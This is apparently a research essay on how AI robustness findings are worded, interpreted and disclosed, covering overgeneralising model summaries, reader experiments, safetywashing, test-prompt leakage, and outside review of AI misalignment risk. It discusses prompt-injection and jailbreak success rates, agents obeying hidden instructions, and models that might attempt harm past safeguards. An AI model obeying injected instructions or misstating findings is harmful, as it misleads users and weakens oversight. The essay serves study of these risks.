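Papers with bolder abstracts tended to get more citations, even after controlling for reviewers' ratings, but boldness had almost no correlation with those ratings. If some of the bold abstracts overclaimed, reviewers don't seem to have rated them lower for it.

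### Summaries written by language models

An author may limit a claim carefully, only for a chatbot to drop the limits when someone asks for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked whether the conclusions had become broader. They counted three changes:

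- A statement about particular people or amounts became a generic claim.
- A result in the past tense moved into the present tense.
- A finding became a recommendation.

One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. A summary of a robustness paper could similarly change "the model resisted emotional stories in this test" to "the model resists emotional manipulation".

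Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. These percentages are net changes across 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. The other 80 had narrow conclusions, and the table shows the share of them that each model made broader.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
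|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 91% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 76% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 33% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 10% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for three of the four models tested with and without the request. Across all the summaries of abstracts, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one such instruction, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", so a more specific one, such as to keep the past tense and name the sample, might work better. Reducing the randomness of the models' word choice to a minimum cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a more typical setting.

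Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because its conclusions did not differ significantly from the originals. That is a weak reason, just as "no significant effect" is weak evidence of robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 22 conclusions broader and only 2 narrower. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Claude did better than most of the other models, but the newer version still broadened more than a quarter of the narrow conclusions.

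For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones, with a 95% interval from 3.06 to 7.70. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the model summaries would have one, which is just over twice the share, not five times. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

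Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and there seems to be no comparable test of the models people use now. Most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, so it isn't safe to assume that the problem has gone away. Surveys of which summaries people prefer can't show whether it has, because a summary that leaves out the sample and the conditions may well be easier to read. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that people often prefer model-written summaries to human ones, but that such ratings may reward fluent writing over coverage of the content.

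The study is also limited as evidence about robustness papers because its source texts came from medical and general science journals, and because Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were false. They treated any broadening as an error because the user had asked only for a summary.

### Robustness and safety papers

No published audit seems to have measured how broadly robustness or safety papers word their conclusions. The closest work examines other features of these papers. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), for example, classifies the attacks on language models in 932 papers and checks which attacks existing benchmarks include. It found one well-known attack under 29 different names in 376 papers, so anyone comparing claims with tests would first have to work out which papers tested the same attack.

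General claims can rest on narrow evidence. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, catalogues 13 papers that targeted GPT-4, 12 that targeted one model with downloadable weights and 10 that targeted another, but only five that targeted Claude and four that targeted Gemini. The review therefore treats its conclusions about closed commercial models as less reliable.

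Anthropic's chart caption about auto mode is worded broadly, while *The Paradox of Robustness* states its finding narrowly, but a few examples like these can't show which habit is more common. Applying the 52.5% figure to robustness papers would be a guess, because authors who attack or defend particular systems may name their models more often than authors in medicine do. They may still describe the manipulations too broadly.

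Even a good audit of these papers would not show whether anyone was misled. A specialist may read "language models" as shorthand for the models in the methods section, while a hospital manager may take it to mean language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure how readers interpret the abstracts. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, found that none of its nine sources studied how practitioners interpret robustness reports.

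## How readers extend a narrow finding

Researchers usually test whether broad conclusions mislead readers by wording one finding in several ways and randomly assigning each reader a version. Most of these experiments use findings from psychology or medicine. Other experiments measure what people expect of an AI model after they see it answer a question or read its benchmark scores. None of these experiments gave readers robustness results, so they apply to robustness papers only by analogy.

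### Generic and past-tense wording

A generic claim doesn't specify how many cases it covers, and people seem to accept such claims when they hold for fewer cases than people would infer from the claim alone. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with made-up creatures called lorches. People often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" even when fewer than half of lorches had them, but people given only the sentence inferred that over 90% did. An author could therefore write "language models resist flattery" in good faith while knowing of several exceptions, and readers might assume there are hardly any.

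In 2019, Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues published a study of 1,149 articles from leading psychology journals. In 89% of the articles, the title, abstract or highlights made at least one generic claim about the results. The researchers found no link between generic claims and sample size. They then ran three experiments with 1,578 students and online participants, who judged findings to be more important when the wording was generic. DeJesus (2020) summarises these experiments in *How scientists communicate*.

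Some of the narrower versions in these experiments changed several things at once. One added "some people", used the past tense and ended with "under certain circumstances". The past tense alone seems to have little effect. Clelland and Haigh point out that four of the sub-studies found no difference in perceived importance between generic and past-tense summaries. A difference appeared only when readers saw both versions together and had to choose the more important one.

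*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared different wordings and different readers in one experiment. The readers were 432 people, 240 of whom had postgraduate or professional degrees, and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each person read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Six were generic, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that".

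Readers rated on a five-point scale how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They also rated its credibility and its impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for generic wording.

| Wording | Perceived generality | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
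| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

In these figures, the past tense did not lower credibility, which may reassure authors who worry that it makes a result look weak. Hedging did lower credibility, but the word "might" may explain most of the drop. When Peters and colleagues asked people how they would report a finding, 64% chose "this study suggests", and several complained that a "might" claim was too vague to need a study. The credibility ratings combine both kinds of hedge, so this explanation can't be confirmed from them.

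Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults 18 real health headlines, each in one of three forms, and asked what percentage of the people described would benefit. The average estimate was 54% for generic headlines ("Exercise helps teens quit smoking"), 55% for the past tense ("helped teens") and 50% with a qualifier ("helps some teens"). The difference between the generic and past-tense averages had a 95% interval of about −1.4 to +2.9 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the past tense did little to narrow what these readers inferred.

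Even the word "some" lowered the estimate by only four points. Readers of the generic headlines gave estimates far below the 90% that people inferred about lorches, probably because they knew from experience that treatments often fail, whereas nobody has any experience of lorches. Readers' prior knowledge may therefore matter more than the grammar. Many people who buy AI systems probably fall between these two cases, with some experience of chatbots but very little of attacks on them.

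### Laypeople, specialists and chatbots

In *Generics in science communication*, specialists rated the conclusions as less general than laypeople did, and chatbots rated them as more general. Compared with laypeople's ratings, psychologists' were 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher.

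Moving a conclusion from the generic to the past tense also lowered psychologists' ratings of generality by about half a point more than laypeople's. A calculation from the published coefficients suggests that laypeople's ratings probably fell by only around 0.2 points, so the conflict with Clelland and Haigh's result is smaller than it looks. The same calculation puts the change for both chatbots close to zero. Careful wording may therefore make little difference to how a chatbot treats a claim, which would fit with the broadened summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee found. When asked how to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people.

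Peters and colleagues think the specialists were cautious because they knew the problems of their own fields. They note that other scientists, such as engineers, did not differ significantly from laypeople. But this group was small, and its average was 0.23 points below that of laypeople, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the caution came from knowledge of a field or from scientific training in general. If field knowledge is the main cause, AI security researchers may read each other's broad claims narrowly and wrongly assume that hospital managers do the same.

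A broad reading may be correct. Someone who takes "Statins reduce the risk" to apply to most people may be describing what the sentence means, and statins may in fact help most people. Peters and colleagues argue that readers were judging more than the literal meaning, because they rated past-tense claims as less general but slightly more credible. But they accept that their questions didn't separate what a claim means from what readers believe. Neither they nor Clelland and Haigh compared the readers' answers with the true figures, so their experiments measure how far wording changes beliefs but not whether those beliefs are too optimistic.

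### Exaggerated reports of medical trials

Experiments on "spin", which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, come closer to measuring false confidence because the researchers know from the start which version of a report is misleading. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues collected abstracts of cancer trials that drew favourable conclusions even though the main result was not statistically significant. They rewrote the abstracts without the spin and randomly gave each of 300 clinicians one version or the other.

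Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as less rigorous, so some may have noticed a problem and been swayed anyway. They were experienced readers, and many had run or published trials. Their expertise doesn't seem to have protected them completely, although the effect was fairly small and the interval only just excludes zero.

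The effects were larger when patients and carers read news stories. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues tested 30 stories on 900 members of an online patient community. Readers rated from 0 to 10 how likely a treatment was to help. Spin raised the average rating by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 points for early non-randomised trials, and 2.3 points for later randomised trials. In 26 of the 30 stories, the spin included extending a result too far, such as from animals to people.

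Part of that difference comes from warnings that the researchers added when they removed the spin, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients. Anyone who learns this has good reason to lower their estimate, however the rest of the story is worded. Boutron and colleagues suggest other reasons why the effect was smaller for abstracts, namely that trialists have more practice at interpreting research and that abstracts give details, such as the sample size, that help readers judge a result.

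A robustness abstract that gives its numbers may have similar protection, but a headline or chart caption usually doesn't. The medical evidence is also scarce and mostly concerns opinions. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* found that only 2 of 35 reports had examined how spin affects readers.

### What one answer suggests about the next

People also extend their own findings about AI. Someone who sees a model answer one question correctly may expect it to answer others correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

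For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a program that learned which pairs were likely to change people's estimates and showed those more often. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If people react to robustness results in the same way, a published failure will change more minds than a published success, which would limit false confidence somewhat.

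Some inferences were reasonable but wrong. One question described three people swapping positions in a football match and asked where one of them ended up. Llama-2 70B answered it correctly. People who saw this became more confident that the model would correctly answer a nearly identical question about the same three people, but it got that one wrong.

These inferences affect how well a model performs in use. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but users choose what to ask, based partly on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues' formula takes this into account:

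performance in use = the sum of h(x|f) × t(x, f) over all questions x

Here h(x|f) is the share of model f's work that consists of question x, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 otherwise. Improving the model raises t for some questions, but it may also change h, because impressed users may start asking it questions it can't answer.

As a result, a better model can do worse in use. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The user correctly works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but assumes that the second can do all three. If the user gives the second model equal amounts of each, the results are:

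first model: 1 × 1 = 100% correct

second model: (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 67% correct

Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm errors do. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second is still more useful unless a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is often the case in medicine or security. A robustness result could do similar harm if it leads a company to give an agent work that exposes it to attacks nobody has tested.

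Vafa and colleagues also report this reversal in real models, but their evidence for it is much weaker. They used BERT to simulate people's beliefs and compared these with the answers of eight language models, so no participants chose tasks for a model. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when the simulated user required 99% confidence, at 0.379 compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a far smaller model.

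At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much users doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. For both models, the simulated users put the chance of a correct answer on these questions at a little over 60%. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions, the gap between the models is too small to show that GPT-4 inspired more misplaced confidence than Alpaca.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

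Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether confidence in an AI system spreads to unrelated tasks. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

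Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. When their final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions at 80% instead of 50% would therefore start the grammar task about 9 to 13 points higher.

Some of this reflects general optimism rather than spillover, because people who are optimistic about AI in one task tend to be optimistic in the next, whatever they have seen. But the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted participants' first estimate in the next, as long as the analysis left out their earlier estimates. General optimism can't explain that, since the order of the tasks was random.

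Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational for people to reset their estimates of an assistant's ability completely when the task changes. That seems too strict, because a system's record on one task is usually some evidence about how it will do on another. In this experiment, though, carrying estimates over was misleading, because the assistant was best at pictures and worst at grammar. Participants then changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence) would require.

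These beliefs affected what people did. When someone's estimate was 10 points higher, their odds of letting the AI answer were about 17% to 20% higher. Since only 3 or 4 of every 10 points carried over to the next task, spillover probably had a modest effect on behaviour. The effect could last longer in real life, where people may not learn the correct answer after every round as participants did. For example, a manager who assumes that a robustness result on trivia also applies to drug doses may get no feedback until something goes wrong.

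### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Readers can also have false confidence before they see any result. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as between a safe reward and a risky one, or a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user and earned a bonus if they came close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

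In a mathematical model by He and colleagues, such mistakes can lead people to delegate too much to AI. The AI's bias is how far its choice departs from what people on average would want, and users anticipate only a fraction r of it. For a user with average preferences, the loss from delegating is the bias squared, so the loss they expect is only r² times the real one. If r is 0.5, they expect a quarter of the real loss.

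This can make an improvement to the AI harmful. In an invented example, a user with r = 0.5 can make the decision alone at a cost of 5.

| AI's bias | Expected loss from delegating | Real loss from delegating | User's choice | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 36 | Decides alone | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | Delegates | 16 |

The less biased AI makes this user worse off, because it seems just good enough to trust. A large enough improvement would remove the problem. If the bias fell to 2, the user would delegate and lose only 4.

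People may misjudge robustness in a similar way, although the experiment did not involve manipulation. Someone who would never obey an instruction hidden in a web page may assume that an AI agent wouldn't either. If so, readers who are overconfident after reading a robustness paper could already have been overconfident before reading it. A study would have to measure what people believe without the paper to find out how much the paper adds to their confidence.

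### Benchmark scores shown before use

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of a buyer who has seen published scores. Their 162 participants each used a GPT or Claude model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, they saw a page with a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from a public leaderboard. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use, and for the others it described a better or worse one.

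After reading the page, participants rated how intelligent they expected the model to be, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.46 when the page described a better model than the one they would use, 5.33 when it was accurate and 4.79 when it described a worse one. The gap narrowed as people used the models but did not close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model people actually used.

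The difference between an exaggerated description and an accurate one is more relevant to false confidence than the gap between the first and last groups, which Morabito and colleagues emphasise. That difference was only 0.13 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.5. Most of the larger gap came from people whom the page had led to expect too little. The page changed the model's name as well as its scores, so participants may have been reacting to "GPT-5" and not to the numbers.

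Experience probably corrects beliefs about a model's writing ability better than beliefs about its robustness. A user can tell within minutes that a model is bad at acronyms, but may work with an agent for months without encountering a prompt injection. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction, the user may not notice. A mistaken belief about robustness could therefore last much longer than the mistaken beliefs in this experiment.

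### An experiment with robustness results

Staff and press reactions to the Claude Code result show some ways people interpret a robustness finding, but they don't show how common each interpretation is or whether different wording would have changed it. Researchers could test this directly by giving readers a robustness result and asking them about cases it doesn't cover. The researchers would need to know the true answers for those cases to tell whether readers were too confident.

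De Marez and colleagues' comparison of 13 manipulations could provide such cases. Readers might see the flip rate for a user who claims to be a professor (below 1%) and then estimate the rate for an expert who endorses the wrong answer, which was 55%. But almost anyone would guess too low on that pair, so using it alone would guarantee a finding of false confidence. The experiment should draw many pairs at random, including some in which the second manipulation had a lower flip rate than the first.

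Each reader would join one of three groups at random. The first would receive no result, the second a narrow report that names the manipulation and the models, and the third a generic claim with the same numbers. For each estimate, the researchers would calculate:

error = measured flip rate − reader's estimate

A positive average error means that readers expect too few failures. Comparing the groups then separates the causes:

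effect of the narrow report = average error after the narrow report − average error with no report

effect of generic wording = average error after the generic claim − average error after the narrow report

Suppose the measured rate averages 40%, and readers estimate 25% on average with no result, 20% after the narrow report and 12% after the generic claim. Their estimates are too low by 15, 20 and 28 points. The first 15 points of error were there before readers saw any result, the narrow report would have added 5, and the generic wording another 8. If the narrow report instead brought estimates closer to the measured rates, publishing it would have reduced false confidence.

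The experiment would need about 400 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, assuming each reader gives one estimate and the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. Three groups would require 1,200 readers, nearly three times as many people as Peters and colleagues tested. The readers should include people who choose AI systems for hospitals or banks as well as AI researchers, since specialists may read the same sentence more narrowly.

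The researchers should also ask readers to make a decision, such as whether to let an agent make payments without review, and pay them a bonus based on how the agent then performs under manipulations the report did not cover. The report's wording might change readers' estimates by several points without changing their decisions. It could also change many decisions if readers were already close to trusting the agent.

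## The risks of publishing a robustness result and of withholding it

Publishing a robustness result could do harm even if careful wording kept every reader suitably cautious, because its readers include attackers and AI developers. Withholding the result also has drawbacks. Most arguments on both sides are about what people would do with the information, and measurements support only some steps in those arguments.

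### What a published result tells an attacker

An attacker can use a paper's list of failed manipulations to decide which ones to skip. Suppose an attacker knows 20 manipulations, only one of which works on a certain model, and tries them in random order. Finding the one that works takes 10.5 tries on average. If a paper shows that 15 of the others fail, five remain and the average drops to 3.

This saving matters if each attempt is slow or risky, for example because it takes a week to prepare or could get the attacker's account closed, but it matters little if a program can send hundreds of attempts in an afternoon. The list can also mislead the attacker into not attacking a defence such as MetaSecAlign, which stopped nearly all static attacks but very few adaptive ones.

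The claim that listing failures causes harm rests on argument, and any harm is probably small in most cases. There is better evidence that publishing successful attacks helps attackers. When Jain and colleagues replayed saved attacks on the model those attacks had already beaten, 67% of the trials succeeded.

A table comparing models helps an attacker who can choose among targets. If attacks succeed against five models 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15% of the time, an attacker who picks a model at random succeeds 6% of the time on average, while one who has seen the table can pick the weakest model and succeed 15% of the time. This only works if the attacker can tell which model each target uses and doesn't much care whom they hit. A thief who wants one particular bank's records can't switch to a bank with a weaker model.

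To help an attacker, the ranking also has to hold for the attacker's method. It may not, since Cisco's rankings for single prompts and longer conversations differed. Buyers can use the same table to avoid the weakest model, so whether publishing it does more harm than good depends partly on whether buyers or attackers act on it first, though this has only been argued, not shown.

### Test prompts as training data

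Developers train language models on text from the web, which may include published test prompts. A model can then learn the right responses to those prompts without getting better at resisting new ones. Developers may also train on the prompts deliberately. This is a sensible way to fix known weaknesses, but the prompts are then no longer a fair test.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites several reviews which warn that exposure to test material can make models seem to generalise better than they do. It also describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well because the models' scores had become too similar. This had happened to 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. Leaked questions could explain the difference, but so could improvements in the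 models.

A tester can look for leakage by publishing half of the prompts and keeping the other half private. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on 500 published prompts and 12% of the time on 500 private ones from the same pool, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published score would then make the model look more robust than it is, whether the developer had trained on the prompts by accident or on purpose.

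### A good score as a reason to drop safeguards

A more robust model can leave a company less safe if the company responds by removing another protection. Suppose a company's AI agent obeys 10% of the malicious instructions it encounters, and a person who approves its actions stops 95% of those attacks. Then 0.5% of attacks get through. The company later buys a model that obeys 1% of such instructions and drops the approval step. Now 1% of attacks get through, twice the earlier rate. If the company had kept the approval step and it still stopped 95%, only 0.05% would have gotten through.

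Companies are most likely to go without a safeguard because of a robustness score when the safeguard is slow or expensive. For this to happen, someone also has to believe that the score covers the attacks the company will face. The experiments on readers suggest that people do extend findings in this way.

Anthropic reported the 720 failed attacks in the same post that announced auto mode as the default, a change that removed most human approval. It is plausible that good scores lead companies to take on more risk, but this case shows only that a good score accompanied less human approval. It doesn't clearly show harm, since auto mode's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

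### What withholding costs

Without published results, buyers have to choose a model based on sales claims or their own tests. Developers of defences may spend months on an approach that someone else has already broken. Attackers probably lose less, because someone with a single target can open an account and test it cheaply. A hospital comparing six products for a dozen uses would have much more testing to do.

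Publishing only some results can be worse than publishing none if the choice depends on what the tests found. Imagine 20 teams each try a different manipulation on a model, and only the three that find a serious weakness publish. Readers see a model that failed every published test, when it passed 17 out of 20. Companies have the opposite incentive, to publish the tests their products passed. Readers can't assume the two biases cancel out, because academic papers and company announcements usually cover different systems and attacks.

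### Underclaiming

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes how research can underclaim, which means implying that the best current AI systems are less capable than they are. This often happens when someone cites an old failure without saying which model failed.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to a reading test and caused many of the best systems of the time to give wrong answers. On the harder version of their test, the best of those systems scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, which halved the error. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

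Bowman also checked ten papers, chosen at random from a 2021 conference, on the weaknesses of language models. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and the median lag between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. A reader of the literature would therefore compare the latest models' successes with much older models' failures. Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time, and that researchers often have reason to choose older models to reproduce effects seen before.

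Test sets collected to fool a model cause another kind of underclaiming. If researchers keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, the model scores 0% on that set, however good it is. Similar models will also do badly. The score is almost no evidence of how often the model fails in general, so it is misleading to quote it without explaining how the researchers chose the questions.

Bowman argues that underclaiming can backfire. People who use a system every day can see that it works, so if researchers tell them it is useless, they may also ignore accurate warnings about the harm it does. Bowman adds that society can't prepare for powerful AI if experts keep understating its progress. Unlike the lag, these consequences are Bowman's argument and not a measured result.

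Gringras and Salahshoor's audit found that the lag is still a problem. Bowman's rule of thumb is also still useful. It is that researchers reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The rule covers only failures because Bowman expects researchers to repeat successes, but not failures, on each new generation of models.

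The argument applies less well to deliberate attacks, for two reasons. Developers now recheck some failures by repeating attack tests on successive models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An old failure also doesn't necessarily make a current model look too weak, because attackers improve along with models, whereas Jia and Liang's distracting sentences stayed the same. A model that resists every attack from 2023 may still fail against one written by a 2026 model.

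### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting general improvements in capability as progress in safety. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, or 56% when they contain typos, and its successor scores 90% and 72%. The developer can truthfully announce a 16-point gain on the typo test. But both models keep 80% of their normal accuracy when typos appear, so the gain may come entirely from the successor being better at answering questions in general.

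Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and combined them into one capability score. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination along which the models differ most. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated:

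capability correlation = rank correlation, across models, between capability score and safety score

A correlation of 100% would mean that the two scores rank the models in the same order. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Test | Capability correlation |
|---|---|
| ANLI (language questions collected to fool older models) | 81.5% |
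| AdvGLUE (typos, paraphrases and other altered text) | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ (altered text from stronger attacks) | 45.8% |
| GCG (jailbreak strings found by following gradients) | −28.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| TAP (jailbreaks written by a language model) | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely correlated with capability. For AdvGLUE, scores on the unaltered questions already had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so altering the text did little to change what the test measured. A developer could improve its score on such a test by training a larger model, without doing any work on robustness.

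The jailbreak results are less certain than they look in the table. With 26 models, a correlation of −31% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −63% to +10%, so there may be no correlation. The results also may not hold for an attacker who adapts to each model. Ren and colleagues describe jailbreaks as "dynamic" tests, in contrast to static ones, but they took their jailbreaks from an existing collection of transferred attacks.

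The correlations have been measured, but it is harder to show that companies exploit them. Ren and colleagues' best example comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ's creators included a part that mainly tests reading comprehension as a comparison for the part that tests bias. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported performance on the comparison part as a safety result. Ren and colleagues conclude that instructions for using a benchmark are too easy to ignore, and that benchmarks should be designed to separate safety from capability.

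A flip rate partly removes the influence of capability, because it counts only answers that were initially right. But a more capable model still tends to have larger truth margins, so it flips less often even if it is just as sensitive to pressure.

The complaint about safetywashing is mainly about who gets the credit. If a more capable model handles typos better, its users benefit, whatever the developer calls the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve by themselves, and want safety researchers to work on problems that won't. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues later found a similar link between accuracy and robustness to rewording, and treated it as good news. The two views are compatible as long as nobody uses the typo result as evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

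More recently, Ulurmak and Kurban recommended reporting capability, robustness and public disclosure separately instead of combining them into a single safety score. The correlations may also have changed since 2024, when Llama 3 70B was among the strongest models in the study. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, the most robust defender, Gemini 4 Argon, was also more capable than the three Gemini models that failed to break it. Developers now train models to resist such attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of that robustness comes from capability.

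### Options between full publication and silence

Researchers can tell the developer first and publish later. This makes most sense for a working attack that the developer can block, since others could use it until then. It does little for a reassuring result, which gives the developer nothing to fix. The developer may also disagree that there is a problem, as when Anthropic told Johann Rehberger that auto mode was behaving as designed. Researchers therefore need a publication date that doesn't depend on the developer's agreement, or users might never hear about the weakness.

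Holding back the test prompts makes them harder to copy or train on, but it also means readers can't tell whether the attacks were any good. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing a few typical prompts, explaining how they wrote the rest, and letting an outside reviewer read the full set. They may also need new prompts for each round of testing, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record what testers send.

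Aggregate results reveal less about individual weaknesses, but they can hide what a buyer most needs to know, such as which of five models to avoid. They can also hide whether failures are spread across scenarios or concentrated in a few, as they were in Anthropic's unprotected browser test. Researchers can often solve this by publishing the number of successful attacks in each scenario without the text of the attacks.

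With outside review, someone who doesn't work for the developer examines the private evidence and publishes a judgement. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, does this for several companies. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should also publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. Outside scientists could then contribute, competitors could copy good safety practices, and everyone could see whether the reviewer had done a good job. Otherwise, a company could choose a friendly reviewer and nobody would notice. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible.

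The amount of evidence published varies between METR's reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR on points where they might have disagreed. METR did describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

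### What a reassuring conclusion rests on

Reviewers can agree with a conclusion but find the evidence for it inadequate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but not on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Part of that evidence was a small survey about how people at the company used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

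The October review raises a more important problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

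Risks of this kind depend on three things:

risk = chance that the model attempts harm × chance that it is able to × chance that safeguards miss it

In the following invented example, two models have the same risk for different reasons.

| | Attempts harm | Is able to | Safeguards miss it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 0.05% |

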